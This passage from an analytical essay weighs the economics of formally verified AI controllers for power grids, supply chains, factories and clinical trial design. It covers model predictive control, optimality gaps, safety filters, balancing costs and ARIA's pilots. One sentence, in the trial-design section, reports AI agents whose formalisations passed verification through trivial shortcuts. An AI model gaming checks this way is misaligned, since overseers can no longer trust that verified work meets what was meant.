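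These are ARIA's own explanations, and a funder has reasons to attribute a change of course to events rather than to disappointing results. Still, the record contains no finding that the pilots failed. ARIA cancelled the next phase while the pilots were still running, and the 2026 thesis still lists grid balancing, supply chains and trial design as eventual uses. Ammann also leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027.

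The cancellation should only slightly lower anyone's confidence that verified controllers can pay. ARIA would have had more reason to continue if the pilots had been finding eager customers, so the chance of cancelling might have been 60 per cent if verified controllers can pay and 80 per cent if they cannot. Someone who began at 50 per cent confidence should then fall to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 43 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but the shift is small for any inputs that take ARIA's strategic reasons seriously. ARIA set up the programme to refute the sceptics' claim that nobody would really use such a controller, but it did not test that claim, because it cancelled the phase that would have made the decisive comparison between a verified controller and the current method in a working business.

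The cybersecurity projects will test part of the economic case for verified controllers. ARIA estimates that a robust defence against purely technical attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide, based on 30 to 40 per cent of all losses from cyberattacks. Most of that value would go to the public rather than to the maker of any one product. But preventing one part in three thousand of those losses would still be worth over £300 million a year, and software makers can release and revise their products quickly. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. If grid operators bought one, that would show they value proofs enough to pay for them. It would not show that they would also pay for a model of demand, wind and gas turbines, which a verified dispatch controller needs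 and a firewall does not.

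## Working out what a proof adds to existing optimisation and control

Operators already use dispatch methods that have their own guarantees, chiefly model predictive control (MPC) and mixed-integer optimisation. A verified dispatch controller would compete with these methods rather than with an unprotected neural network, so the incremental value of a proof is what it adds to them.

### Planning again every few minutes

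An MPC controller works in a loop, which Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, sets out formally. It measures the current state, uses a model to find the cheapest plan for the next N steps that respects every limit, and carries out only the first step. Then it measures again and makes a new plan. A dispatcher might plan two hours ahead, apply the first five minutes and start over. Each time, the controller minimises

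ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_N₋₁, u_N₋₁) + F(x_N)

where x is the predicted state, u the command, ℓ the cost of one step and F a charge that depends on where the plan ends.

The optimiser rejects any plan that breaks the limits in its model, but a plan can respect those limits and still lead to a dead end, where every further plan would break them. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a cart that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 25 centimetres to stop, so if it has only 15 left, no new plan can stop it in time. A grid reaches a similar dead end if its controller switches off power plants 90 minutes before the evening peak and they take two hours to restart.

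*Recursive feasibility* is the guarantee that this can't happen in the model. Designers usually obtain it by making every plan end in a region, such as the cart standing still, where some safe command can always keep the system. After one step, the rest of the old plan plus one of those safe commands is an acceptable plan, so the optimiser always has at least one.

Engineers can also prove *stability*, meaning that the system settles at a desired operating point. Under Grüne's conditions, the total penalty of the best remaining plan falls at every step by at least that step's penalty, so the system must approach the point where the penalty is zero.

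There is even a limit on how much money short-sighted planning can waste. Suppose that, from any state, the best plan of any length up to N costs at most γ times the cheapest possible single step. A simplified form of Grüne's result then says that the total cost is at most 1/α times the lowest possible, where

α = 1 − (γ − 1)ᴺ / [γᴺ⁻¹ − (γ − 1)ᴺ⁻¹]

In the model with γ = 2, planning five steps ahead costs at most 7 per cent more than perfect foresight, and planning ten steps ahead costs at most 0.2 per cent more. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) replaced the required end region with a weighted tail in the plan's cost. They proved that the set of states with guaranteed feasibility and stability grows with the weight.

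These theorems have gaps that matter for dispatch. Grüne's stability result assumes that the cost function is lowest at one desired operating point, which suits a reactor held at a fixed temperature better than a grid that keeps switching to the cheapest fuel. A separate theory, economic MPC, covers the grid's case. The results also assume that model error is negligible. As Lee points out, they describe an ideal optimiser, whereas a real one may stop early or miss its deadline.

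A guarantee from model predictive control (MPC) holds relative to a model, just as a proof certificate does. Robust MPC allows for a stated range of errors by tightening the limits, so the real system stays within the original ones as long as the errors stay in range. This safety margin leaves the controller less room to optimise.

### Schedules with a known gap

Operators also have to decide which plants to switch on. Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson (2018), in *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem*, describe this as choosing each generator's on/off status and output to meet forecast demand at the lowest cost, within physical and operating limits. Ten plants over 24 hours have 2²⁴⁰ on/off combinations, far too many to try.

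A mixed-integer solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying every possible schedule. It first solves a relaxed problem in which a plant can be partly on. This problem is easy to solve, and the cost of its solution is a lower bound on the cost of any real schedule. The solver then picks one plant and hour, solves the relaxed problem once with the plant on and once with it off, and continues down each branch. It discards any branch whose lower bound exceeds the cost of the best complete schedule found so far.

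The *optimality gap* is the difference between the best schedule found and the lowest remaining bound. *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (2025) explains that users normally stop at a target gap rather than continuing to zero. Energy Exemplar's *Performance MIP Relative Gap*, a page from a software manual, suggests a gap of 0.1 to 1 per cent for scheduling and dispatch.

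This limits how much better optimisation can be worth. On the invented grid, which costs £10 billion a year to run, if the solver stops at a gap of 0.1 per cent, no controller using the same model and limits can save more than £10 million a year. The 1 per cent saving assumed earlier would require a solver set to the loosest tolerance and a competitor that closed the gap completely. Many of the easy savings have also already been made. The US grid operator PJM was saving $90 million a year after it adopted the method in 2004, according to slides published by the US energy regulator, FERC (2018).

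Numerical problems can cause the solver to return a schedule that slightly violates a limit (*Warm-Startable Progressive Integrality Outer-Inner Approximation for AC Unit Commitment with Conic Formulation*, 2026). But a short program that checks each finished schedule would catch such violations without a learned controller.

### What is left to gain

Larger savings have to come from outside the gap. One possible source is speed, because a neural network trained to imitate a slow optimiser can produce a solution in milliseconds. That helps only where the optimiser now finishes too late or covers too few cases, and other methods can be fast too. *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Sub-hourly Mechanical and Ramp Constraints* (2026) reports a conventional shortcut that ran thousands of times faster than a standard solver and, on the largest problem that solver could finish (270 generators),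 switched on the same plants. The comparison used an open-source solver and a grid without transmission lines, so it probably overstates the shortcut's advantage. Even so, a verified neural network would have to beat methods like this one as well as the slow optimiser.

Problems that optimisers can't handle look more promising. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by switching connections inside a substation, which costs almost nothing. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations. No known method finds the best one at realistic scale, so operators rely on what worked before. Because this baseline is weak, the possible gain is large. Non-linear physics alone looks less promising, since *Safe-by-Design* (2025) constructs an approximate non-linear MPC that provably stays within its limits for all time.

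Letting a controller act without a human is worth most where a person now makes the decisions and is too slow or too expensive. It adds no value where model predictive control already runs the process automatically.

### A margin of 10 per cent

Proofs could also have economic value by letting operators use capacity they now hold back. In an invented example, a power line can safely carry 1,000 MW from a region with cheap electricity to one where it is expensive, but the operator schedules at most 900 MW. Of the 100 MW held back, 60 MW covers forecast errors and equipment faults, and 40 MW covers doubt about how the controller will react to them.

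A proof that bounds the controller's reactions removes the need for the 40 MW, so the margin falls to 6 per cent and the line can carry 940 MW. If power is £20 per MWh cheaper at the sending end and the line is full for 3,000 hours a year, the released capacity is worth 40 × £20 × 3,000 = £2.4 million a year. If robust MPC could have justified a margin of 7 per cent without the proof, the proof adds only 10 MW, worth £600,000 a year.

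A proof can also widen the margin. To cover every possible disturbance, a verification tool typically encloses all the states the grid could reach in a simple shape, such as a box. The box includes some states the grid can't reach, but the tool has to treat them as reachable when it calculates the next box, so the error grows.

Suppose the true worst case is still 60 MW, but each step of the calculation inflates the bound by 15 per cent. After three steps, the smallest margin the tool can certify is 60 × 1.15³ = 91 MW, and the gain shrinks from £2.4 million to about £0.5 million a year. After six steps, it is 139 MW. The operator can then schedule only 861 MW, which is 39 MW less than before the proof, and loses £2.3 million a year. The controller is equally safe in both cases. Tighter bounds are possible, but they take more computing and more expert time.

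### Where to put the proof

Engineers can try to prove that the network itself is safe before putting it into service. They start with a robust MPC that remains safe even if every command is wrong by up to some amount ε. Then they train a network to copy it and establish that the copy never differs from the original by more than ε. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the network then inherits the original's feasibility and stability, and presents a training method designed to meet a chosen ε from the start.

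Establishing the error bound takes the most work. Earlier researchers relied on sampling and a statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality, according to *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026). By that inequality, it takes about 690 million independent trials to be 99.9999 per cent sure that the true failure rate is no more than one in 10,000 above the observed rate. (If no trial fails, a sharper formula needs only about 140,000.) A formal proof doesn't depend on a sample, but current tools limit the size of the network, and retraining it means proving the bound again. A larger tolerance ε also means the original MPC has to stay further from its limits, to allow for the network's approximation error.

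With a safety filter, engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. The network proposes a command, the filter uses a model to predict the result, and if that result would break a limit, the filter substitutes a command that keeps the system within its limits. The proof has to show that every command the filter lets through leaves the system in a state where another safe command exists. This is recursive feasibility again, and Grüne warns that finding a suitable set of states is generally very difficult. But once engineers have found one, they can replace the network without changing the proof.

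Another option is to let an unverified controller run the system and keep a backup ready. In the usual version, the simplex architecture, engineers prove that the backup can keep the system safe if it takes over within a certain region of states, and a runtime monitor switches to the backup before the system leaves that region.

The *black-box simplex architecture* doesn't need a proof about the backup controller either. Before the system carries out a proposed command, the backup controller computes a complete plan from the resulting state to a safe resting condition, and a checker tests the plan against the model. If the plan fails, the system rejects the command and follows the last plan that passed. For dispatch, the existing optimiser could supply the plans, and the resting condition could be a state with every line within its limits and enough reserve for the next hour.

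The proof then covers the checker and the resting condition, but neither controller. Testing one plan from one measured state is much easier than proving something about every state a grid could be in, and the bounds can't loosen as much. However, the backup must produce a plan before each command, which loses some of the network's speed. The loss is smaller than it might seem, because the plan has to be safe but doesn't have to be cheap.

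Filters and backups may preserve most of the gain because the network remains in control most of the time. Suppose the network would save £20 million a year more than the best alternative, but a filter overrides it in 2 per cent of steps and loses the saving in those steps. The owner still gets £19.6 million a year. If verifying the network in advance would avoid the overrides but cost £10 million more, the extra £0.4 million a year would take 25 years to cover that cost.

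That calculation fails if the filter has to intervene constantly, if no safe fallback exists, or if the system needs an answer faster than any check can run, as some power electronics do. Where it holds, supporters can fairly say that the network and its filter together are still a verified controller, only a cheaper one. But a buyer may then not need AI that can find very difficult proofs, which was a large part of what the Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop.

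### Learned control on simulated grids

All of this assumes that the learned controller produces a gain worth protecting. The strongest recent result on that point comes from Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*. They simulated a standard test network with 123 buses (connection points) and three devices that shift power between its phases to even out the load. They trained the controller on 56 days of data and tested it on eight others, with a decision every three minutes. A learned classifier rates each proposed action, and a second learned policy replaces any action the classifier rates unsafe.

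The baseline, a full non-linear optimiser that took each day's demand and solar output as given, scored an average of 0.989 on a measure of how well the network was balanced. The learned controller scored 0.957, ahead of four other learning methods at 0.929 to 0.935. The learned controller broke the voltage limits in about two of 3,840 test steps (0.05 per cent), and never by more than 0.4 per cent of the normal voltage.

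The network did slightly worse than the optimiser, so any case for it rests on speed. It took 6 milliseconds per decision, or 11 with the safety check. The optimiser took 11 to 25 minutes to plan a day and often failed to finish, but that averages only 1.4 to 3.1 seconds for each of the day's 480 decisions. It would be too slow to replan a whole day every three minutes, but an operator could have it plan a shorter period each time, as MPC does. Hussain and colleagues did not test that.

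They also derived what they call a soft guarantee, that the chance of a violation is at most the classifier's expected error. Nobody knows that error for days unlike the training data. They offer a second bound, on the share of unsafe actions that the classifier confidently rates safe, but their argument only limits the share of all actions that are both unsafe and confidently rated safe. Since unsafe actions are rare, the first share could be much higher than the second.

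Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a filter, there called a shield, on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. A line failed on a 14-bus grid, and the controller had to keep the power on for up to 200 steps. Averages over 20 runs were:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading (limit = 1) | Overrides |
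|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Malik's shield clearly helped, but with the simpler controller the lines still exceeded the limit it was meant to enforce. The shield looks one step ahead and responds to an unsafe proposal by doing nothing, which is unlikely to relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded. Recursive feasibility rules out such dead ends, where the controller has no safe action left. The shield also checks actions with the simulator's own model, so it has no model error, an advantage no real operator can expect.

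On a larger grid, without the forced outage, every version lasted all 200 steps, including the one with no protection. The experiment compares learned controllers only with one another, not with an optimiser, so it can't show incremental value over existing optimisation.

Marchesini and colleagues built a harder test with RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz. Controllers had to keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps. With help from simple rules based on operators' practice, the best one lasted 99 per cent of the month on a 14-bus grid. On grids of 36 and 118 buses, none lasted more than 29 per cent of the month, or about nine days. Most of these tasks involved substation switching, where the possible gain looked largest.

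The controller trained with explicit safety constraints struggled even on the smallest grid and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained ones. The controllers used off-the-shelf algorithms and at most 48 hours of training, so better methods should improve on these results. But *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring among the recurring gaps in power systems and three other fields.

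Even a perfect score would not show that such a system is ready for a control room. Marchesini and colleagues note that real grids have hundreds or thousands of buses and that their own demand data are synthetic. Operators must also keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single component, but the simulator disconnects lines at random, so it tests only the failures that happen to occur.

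## Estimating the gains in power grids, logistics and factories

Simulated grids can't show what a verified controller would earn, so an estimate has to start from what real operators spend. It takes four numbers:

captured value = C × s × (1 − u) × k

C is the yearly cost of the activity, s is the share of it that better decisions could remove, u is the share of that saving that unverified tools would deliver anyway, and k is the share of the rest that the operator keeps. Published accounts usually establish C, but the other factors are mostly judgement. Because s, 1 − u and k are multiplied together, setting each at twice its true value makes the estimate eight times too high.

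### Britain's balancing bill

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances the grid largely by paying generators to change their output. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) puts the cost at £3.093 billion for the year to March 2026, up from £2.7 billion the year before, according to pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain*. Costs are still rising, with NESO spending £302 million in July 2026, compared with £167 million in July 2025. *Cost of switching off wind farms passes £1.5bn, topping 2025 total* (Young, 2026) reports that, by the supplier Octopus Energy's count, wind farm constraint costs for 2026 had passed the 2025 total by early October.

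Most of the money goes on managing full transmission lines. When the wind is strong in Scotland, the lines south can't carry all the power, so NESO pays some generators to produce less and others, typically gas plants, to produce more. *Grid lock* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) puts the cost at £2.0 billion in 2025/26 and cites a NESO forecast of £3.9 billion for 2027.

A large balancing bill doesn't mean that better dispatch could save a large amount, because no dispatch method can send power through lines that are unavailable. Balancing cost about £24.8 million on Thursday 12 March 2026 and £2.5 million a week later, although the same control room made the decisions on both days. The costs differed because the first day had the month's strongest wind and many lines out of service in Scotland, while the second had the month's weakest wind.

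One estimate for the whole bill, with guesses for everything after the first row, runs as follows:

| Step | Assumption | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| Total balancing cost (C) | NESO's figure | £3,093m |
| Removable by better decisions (s) | 5% | £155m |
| Left after unverified tools (1 − u) | 20% of that | £31m |
| Kept by the operator (k) | 10% of that | £3m |

The 5 per cent comes from an American estimate of what better grid models could save, and it is probably generous for a bill that depends so much on missing transmission lines. The 20 per cent comes from the invented dispatch example, where a good unverified optimiser got four fifths of the saving. If the regulator refused every unverified tool, the third row would be £155 million. To be worth £300 million a year on this bill alone, a verified controller would have to remove nearly 10 per cent of the bill on top of what other tools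 could remove.

The last row may still be too high. NESO recovers its balancing costs through a charge, so a saving goes to those who pay the charge, and not all of it is a saving to society. NESO's *Balancing costs* warns that some reductions need extra investment elsewhere in the system, and that some balancing costs replace costs that consumers would otherwise have paid in another way. The regulator, Ofgem, no longer judges NESO's balancing costs against a preset benchmark, so NESO's incentive to reduce them is largely reputational. NESO might buy a verified controller because it serves the public, but it wouldn't make much money from it.

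Supporters can point to signs that the effect of decisions is larger than 5 per cent. NESO estimates that better planning of line outages saved £329 million in March 2026, almost as much as it spent on balancing that month. It also publishes a skip rate, which measures how often the control room passes over a cheaper unit for a more expensive one. The rate was 30 per cent in March and 39 per cent in July, so some savings are being missed.

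People can check an outage plan before they use it, so the planner needs no proof. Many of the skipped units are batteries and other small plants, and the control room used to struggle to instruct so many of them at once. In December 2023 NESO began using a new platform that sends instructions in bulk. The platform is ordinary software, and it has raised monthly battery volumes to more than fifteen times their April 2023 level.

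Other remedies that don't rely on formal verification are on their way. Dynamic line rating lets a line carry more power when the weather cools it, and NESO projects that it could save consumers up to £400 million in 2030, according to EnergyMarketPrice (2026). LCP Delta's *Reformed National Pricing Measures on GB Grid Constraint Costs* (2026) calculates that changes to market rules could cut constraint costs in 2030 by up to 60 per cent. Both would reduce constraint costs before a verified controller arrived. Late construction would keep those costs higher, and the National Audit Office's *Upgrading the electricity transmission network* found in September 2026 that grid upgrades were struggling to keep to the government's schedule.

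The main obstacle in Britain is full power lines, not a missing proof. *Britain's zombie exports cost £36m in four days* (Watts, 2026) describes a week in November when NESO repeatedly warned that it might run short of power. Each time, NESO had excluded more generation because of full lines than the possible shortfall.

### What American operators gained from better software

US regulators have argued for years that operators lose money by simplifying the physics. The equations for alternating current are non-linear, and solvers for them can be slow or return no answer, so operators use a linear approximation. *History of Optimal Power Flow and Formulations* (Cain, O'Neill and Castillo, 2012), the first of FERC's *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers*, suggested that approximations might waste tens of billions of dollars a year. In Physics Today's *Models poised to boost grid efficiency*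 (2016), Richard O'Neill, then the regulator's chief economic adviser, estimated that better models could trim 5 to 10 per cent from wholesale costs of $250 billion to $300 billion a year, or between $12.5 billion and $30 billion. O'Neill added that nobody knew exactly how far dispatch was from the best solution, so these figures are an expert's guesses about s, not measurements.

The savings credited to particular changes are much smaller. *Physics Today* puts the gain from PJM's improved scheduling of generators at $250 million a year, while the regulator's 2018 slides give $90 million. The two figures may cover different years or different parts of the market. *MISO R&D on Improving Market Clearing Software for Future Market Enhancements* (Chen and Harrison, 2018) estimates that a more detailed model of combined-cycle gas plants would be worth $34 million a year to MISO, which runs the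 grid in much of the central US. O'Neill thought that the combined incremental improvements to power-flow models had saved as much as $5 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of wholesale costs.

None of this required a proof about the software, although some of it concerned safety. In one hour of a MISO day-ahead schedule, the flow into a southern zone could not exceed 750 MW, even if the zone's largest generator failed. The schedule would have let it reach 839 MW. MISO's older remedy was to require a fixed amount of reserve inside the zone. A 284 MW requirement slightly raised the flow after a failure, to 841 MW, because plants in the zone had to generate less to leave room for the reserve, and imports made up the difference. The price of reserve there rose from $7 to $1,106.50. When engineers instead wrote the limit on the flow after a failure directly into the optimisation, the flow was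 exactly 750 MW and the price was $15.31. The improvement came from stating the right requirement. A verified controller would also need that requirement, but an ordinary optimiser could meet it once it was stated.

Other gains came from giving conventional methods more to optimise. US markets that optimise dispatch across several regions have saved more than $4.0 billion since they began, according to Brattle's *The Need for Intertie Optimization*. Even line switching, where learned controllers looked most promising because the baseline is weak, already has a commercial product. NewGrid's *Topology Optimization Case Studies* (2024) reports that the company's software saved customers of the utility Alliant $24 million over two years, 49 per cent of their congestion costs. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if even half the saving is real, the baseline for switching is improving.

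The lack of guarantees keeps better solvers out of control rooms to some extent. Christopher DeMarco, an engineer quoted in *Physics Today*, said operators most dread having to buy power with no answer from the software, so they prefer a reliable approximation. He proposed that the software fall back on a less accurate answer whenever the best method fails, which requires no proof certificate.

Neural solvers are the modern version of the same problem. The solver in *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) finds a dispatch up to 81 times faster than a standard non-linear solver, and beats the linear approximation on cost and on respecting the grid's limits. Puech and colleagues also explain why such tools see little practical use. Most of them encourage solutions that respect the limits but don't guarantee them, which supports the case for proofs. They also tend to handle only one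 task or one size of grid, assume that fuel costs never change, and learn from synthetic data. A proof would fix only the missing guarantee, and a conventional program can do that more cheaply by checking each dispatch before anyone uses it.

### HASH's hundred interviews

Supply chains look more favourable at first, because people still make many of the decisions by hand. In 2025 HASH, the start-up leading ARIA's SAILS project, studied how they do this through more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. It wrote up the results in ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. HASH sells software for this kind of work and is looking for pilot customers, so its findings about demand deserve some suspicion. Its findings about obstacles are more credible because they don't help it sell the software.

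HASH chose six uses:

| Use | Decisions | Figures cited |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature management | Reroute or pause a shipment that is getting too warm | Losses of €4bn a year on vaccines in Europe, over $35bn on all medicines worldwide |
| Supplier management | Audit a supplier or move orders elsewhere | 19% of organisations put their exposure to a major incident at $500m or more |
| Production planning | Set schedules and planning assumptions | 10–20% more output, 30–50% less downtime |
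| Capacity planning | Build, expand or close plants | Operating costs up to 20% lower |
| Disruption response | Speed up shipments or reallocate stock | None |
| Scaling up recipes | Adjust a process for larger equipment | 10% more yield, 30% fewer rejected batches |

None of these figures measures the effect of a verified controller. Most come from consultancies, and several describe the benefits of digital tools in general, so they belong in u as much as in s. The $35 billion is a loss rather than a saving, and some of it would occur regardless of what anyone decided.

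Suppose a company loses £10 million of stock a year to heat and could save £3 million of it by rerouting shipments in time. If live sensors and a planner with a telephone would save £2 million of that, a controller could add only £1 million. HASH's simplest safety rule, never to deliver a batch that has failed, doesn't require a proof about the AI, because a few lines of code can block any batch whose temperature log shows a breach.

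A proof could be more useful when it covers a whole network. Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, argues in a notebook hosted by Ink & Switch that a plan which is safe in ordinary times may fail when a supplier collapses, a port closes and demand jumps at the same time. Past data can't contain every such combination, but a verifier could check all those included in the world model. I think this is the best reason to want proofs in logistics, although the model's probabilities would be least reliable for these combinations because companies have so few examples to estimate them from.

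Whether companies are waiting for proofs is a separate question. When HASH's project began, Dalrymple said in *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (HASH, 2025) that the lack of ironclad safety assurances was limiting the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The interviews partly support this. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025), which covers the first 35 or so interviews, found that some teams wouldn't rely on AI even when its error rate was negligible, because they couldn't trace its reasons or get any assurance about them. They redid the work by hand, so the AI saved them nothing.

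But a certificate that a decision meets a specification doesn't explain to a planner why the software dropped a supplier. Planners also told Pickering that they override their tools because the inputs are wrong, for example when changeover times in the system don't match the factory floor or the pandemic has distorted the sales history. A proof doesn't cover this kind of model error.

Access to usable data was the most consistent barrier to HASH's pilots. Many of the other barriers also involved information. Experts haven't written down the reasons for their decisions, suppliers can't or won't share data, and company rules restrict what information may leave the premises. Some firms were too busy replacing their main business software to try anything else. Pickering had earlier rejected the belief that existing data aren't good enough for AI, since some firms benefited quickly with little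 more than spreadsheets. Both findings can be right, because drafting minutes takes much less data than building a world model of a supply network. Many interviewees didn't want full automation in the near term, and HASH expects to start with tools that support human decisions.

Conventional methods are already hard to beat in the parts of logistics that have good data. The parcel company UPS built ORION, a system that plans routes for 55,000 American drivers. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) puts its cost at more than $295 million and its expected savings at $300 million to $400 million a year. The work won the 2016 Franz Edelman Award for operations research, whose judges examine the claimed benefits, though less thoroughly than a full financial audit would. ORION uses heuristics and has no proof of safety. UPS worked hard to get drivers and managers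 to accept it. A verified route planner would now have to improve on ORION rather than on routes that drivers plan by hand.

### Closer to the limit

Factories have earned money from better control for decades, mostly by running closer to a limit. Suppose a plant makes 100,000 tonnes of food powder a year and sells it at £500 a tonne, and the powder may contain at most 2 per cent water. Moisture varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so the operator aims three standard deviations below the limit, at 1.4 per cent. If model predictive control halves the variation, the target can rise to 1.7 per cent. The plant then sells 300 tonnes more from the same ingredients, worth £150,000 a year, and uses less fuel for drying.

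If a learned controller cuts the standard deviation again, from 0.1 to 0.08, the target rises to 1.76 per cent and the extra gain is £30,000. The conventional controller already provides most of the gain. A proof doesn't reduce the variation, so, as with the power line, it can only help by letting operators remove any extra margin they kept because they distrusted the controller.

The best-known results for learned control come from cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Google, 2018) reported that an AI system running the cooling in several of Google's data centres was saving about 30 per cent of the energy on average. This figure compares the sites with their own past performance, so factors other than the AI could explain some of the saving. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested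 a related system against the existing controllers at two commercial sites and found savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. These results are a better guide to what an ordinary building might save.

Google used several safeguards in place of a proof. The system discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence, and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The local control system then checked them again. Operators could take over at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules. These safeguards are close to the safety filter and backup described earlier.

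In at least one case, at a chemical plant, the baseline was weak. In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a learned controller run a distillation column for 35 days. People had been adjusting the valves by hand because existing automatic methods could not control that part of the plant. JSR later adopted the controller, and the companies reported a 40 per cent cut in steam use compared with manual control. The figure is the companies' own and covers a single column, but the case shows that a manufacturer was willing to put an unproved AI in charge of a chemical process where existing automatic methods had failed.

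Supporters can fairly answer that these successes are a selective sample. A cooling system changes slowly, so operators usually have time to switch the AI off if it makes a mistake. They would not have that time with a reactor that can overheat in seconds, and companies that rejected AI for that reason don't publish case studies about it. A proof might persuade those companies to use AI, but published successes can't show how many such plants there are or how much they would gain from better control.

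Where AI already runs without a proof, a supplier would have to spread the cost of one over many sites. For a building that spends £500,000 a year on cooling, the 9 to 13 per cent saving found by Luo and colleagues would be worth £45,000 to £65,000 a year without a proof. If a proof let the controller use a wider range of settings and save another 2 per cent, it would add £10,000 a year. That would not pay for a £1 million proof at one building, but a hundred buildings with the same equipment would recover the cost in a year if one model fitted them all.

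## Estimating the gains in clinical trials and biomanufacturing

Drug companies look like promising customers for proofs because their regulators demand evidence for every method, mistakes can injure patients, and a delay of a few months can cost tens of millions of dollars. Medicine's closest precedent for verified controllers is that regulators accept some statistical methods partly because mathematicians have proved limits on their error rates.

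### Error rates and toxic doses

The design of a clinical trial is a set of rules, written in advance, for who gets which treatment and how to judge the results. Mathematicians can prove how such rules behave. The *false-positive rate* is the probability of finding an effect when there is none, and regulators usually want it to be at most 5 per cent. Suppose researchers test the data halfway through and again at the end, each time at the 5 per cent level. A useless drug then has two chances to look effective, so the rate rises to 8.3 per cent. Testing at about 2.9 per cent each time brings the rate back to 5 per cent.

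The same kind of calculation gives a trial's *power*, the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size, and can limit how many patients receive a harmful dose. In the traditional "3+3" design for early cancer trials, three patients get a dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher one. If one does, three more get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three has a severe reaction. At most six people get any one dose. If a dose would cause a severe reaction in half of all patients, the chance that the trial moves to a higher dose is 0.5³ + (3 × 0.5³) × 0.5³, or 17 per cent.

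A proof cannot show that a drug works before a trial has tested it, and it cannot make patients enrol. *Safety-Driven Response Adaptive Randomisation* (Chiaruttini, Pin and Villar, 2025) describes CAPP-IT, a British trial of a vitamin meant to make chemotherapy easier to tolerate. The trial needed 270 patients for 80 per cent power, but recruitment was slow and it closed after enrolling 106. By the standard formula, that reduced its power to about 45 per cent. The original calculation was sound, but it assumed that the trial would recruit all 270 patients.

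### A pilot in trial design

Lindus Health (2025), which runs trials for drug developers, announced a pilot with Nobuko Yoshida's computer science group at Oxford under the Safeguarded AI programme. The partners planned an AI system that would recommend trial designs and back them with verifiable guarantees. They hoped to shorten set-up and cut costs. Clinical Insider's *Lindus receives UK funding for safe AI trial design optimization project* (2025) reported that they also hoped to win over researchers who have been reluctant to use AI. Neither partner appears to have published a result.

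Lindus charges a fixed price per study, so it would keep any saving in running costs, at least until competitors forced its prices down. This gives it an incentive that Britain's grid operator lacks. But Lindus would need a controller that beats existing software, and statisticians can already calculate the power of a standard design in seconds and run simulations for complicated ones. With 10,000 simulated trials, an estimated false-positive rate of 5 per cent has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, and it applies only to the scenario they simulated. A proof could cover a range of scenarios, but this advantage is probably small when more simulations take so little computing time.

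Choosing the right design is harder than calculating its error rates. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TrialDesignBench*, asked five language models to recommend designs for 617 early cancer trials and compared the answers with a reference that experts had validated. They averaged accuracy over the types of design, so that rare types counted as much as common ones:

| What the models received | Average accuracy |
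|---|---|
| Basic description of the trial | 23% |
| Plus details from the protocol | 31% |
| Plus factors that experts look for but protocols leave out | 53% |
| Plus the experts' decision tree | 73% |

The last score is inflated because the reference answers came from the same decision tree. But four of the five models were more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. The most common mistake was misjudging whether side effects would appear too late to guide the next patients' doses.

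A proof wouldn't catch that mistake, because it can establish the error rates of an unsuitable design as rigorously as those of a suitable one. Translating a protocol into formal language can also go wrong. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), two AI agents independently formalised a trial's eligibility rules. Their formal versions could pass verification through trivial shortcuts, even when the agents had not agreed on what the rules meant.

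### What a day is worth

For decades, people in the industry said that a company loses $4 million or more in sales for each day a drug is late. *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025), from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, puts the loss at about $800,000. That figure is the average, across 645 drugs, of each drug's total sales divided by the days since its launch. The same team's journal paper, *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development* (2024), gives $500,000 for what seems to be the same set of drugs. Healthcare Economist's *Time is money* (2024) notes that the journal version removed drugs with unusually high sales, which may explain the difference.

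A phase II or III trial costs an average of about $40,000 a day to run, excluding the company's own staff and infrastructure (Getz, 2024, *How Much Does a Day of Delay in a Clinical Trial*).

Sales are not profit, and most drugs that enter trials never reach the market. Suppose a company keeps 70 per cent of sales after the costs of making and selling the drug, and the chance of approval is 10 per cent at the start of phase I and 60 per cent at the start of phase III. These percentages are guesses. Before discounting, a day saved is then worth:

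| | Phase I | Phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit from an earlier launch | $35,000–56,000 | $210,000–336,000 |
| Daily cost of running the trial | $7,829 | $55,716 |

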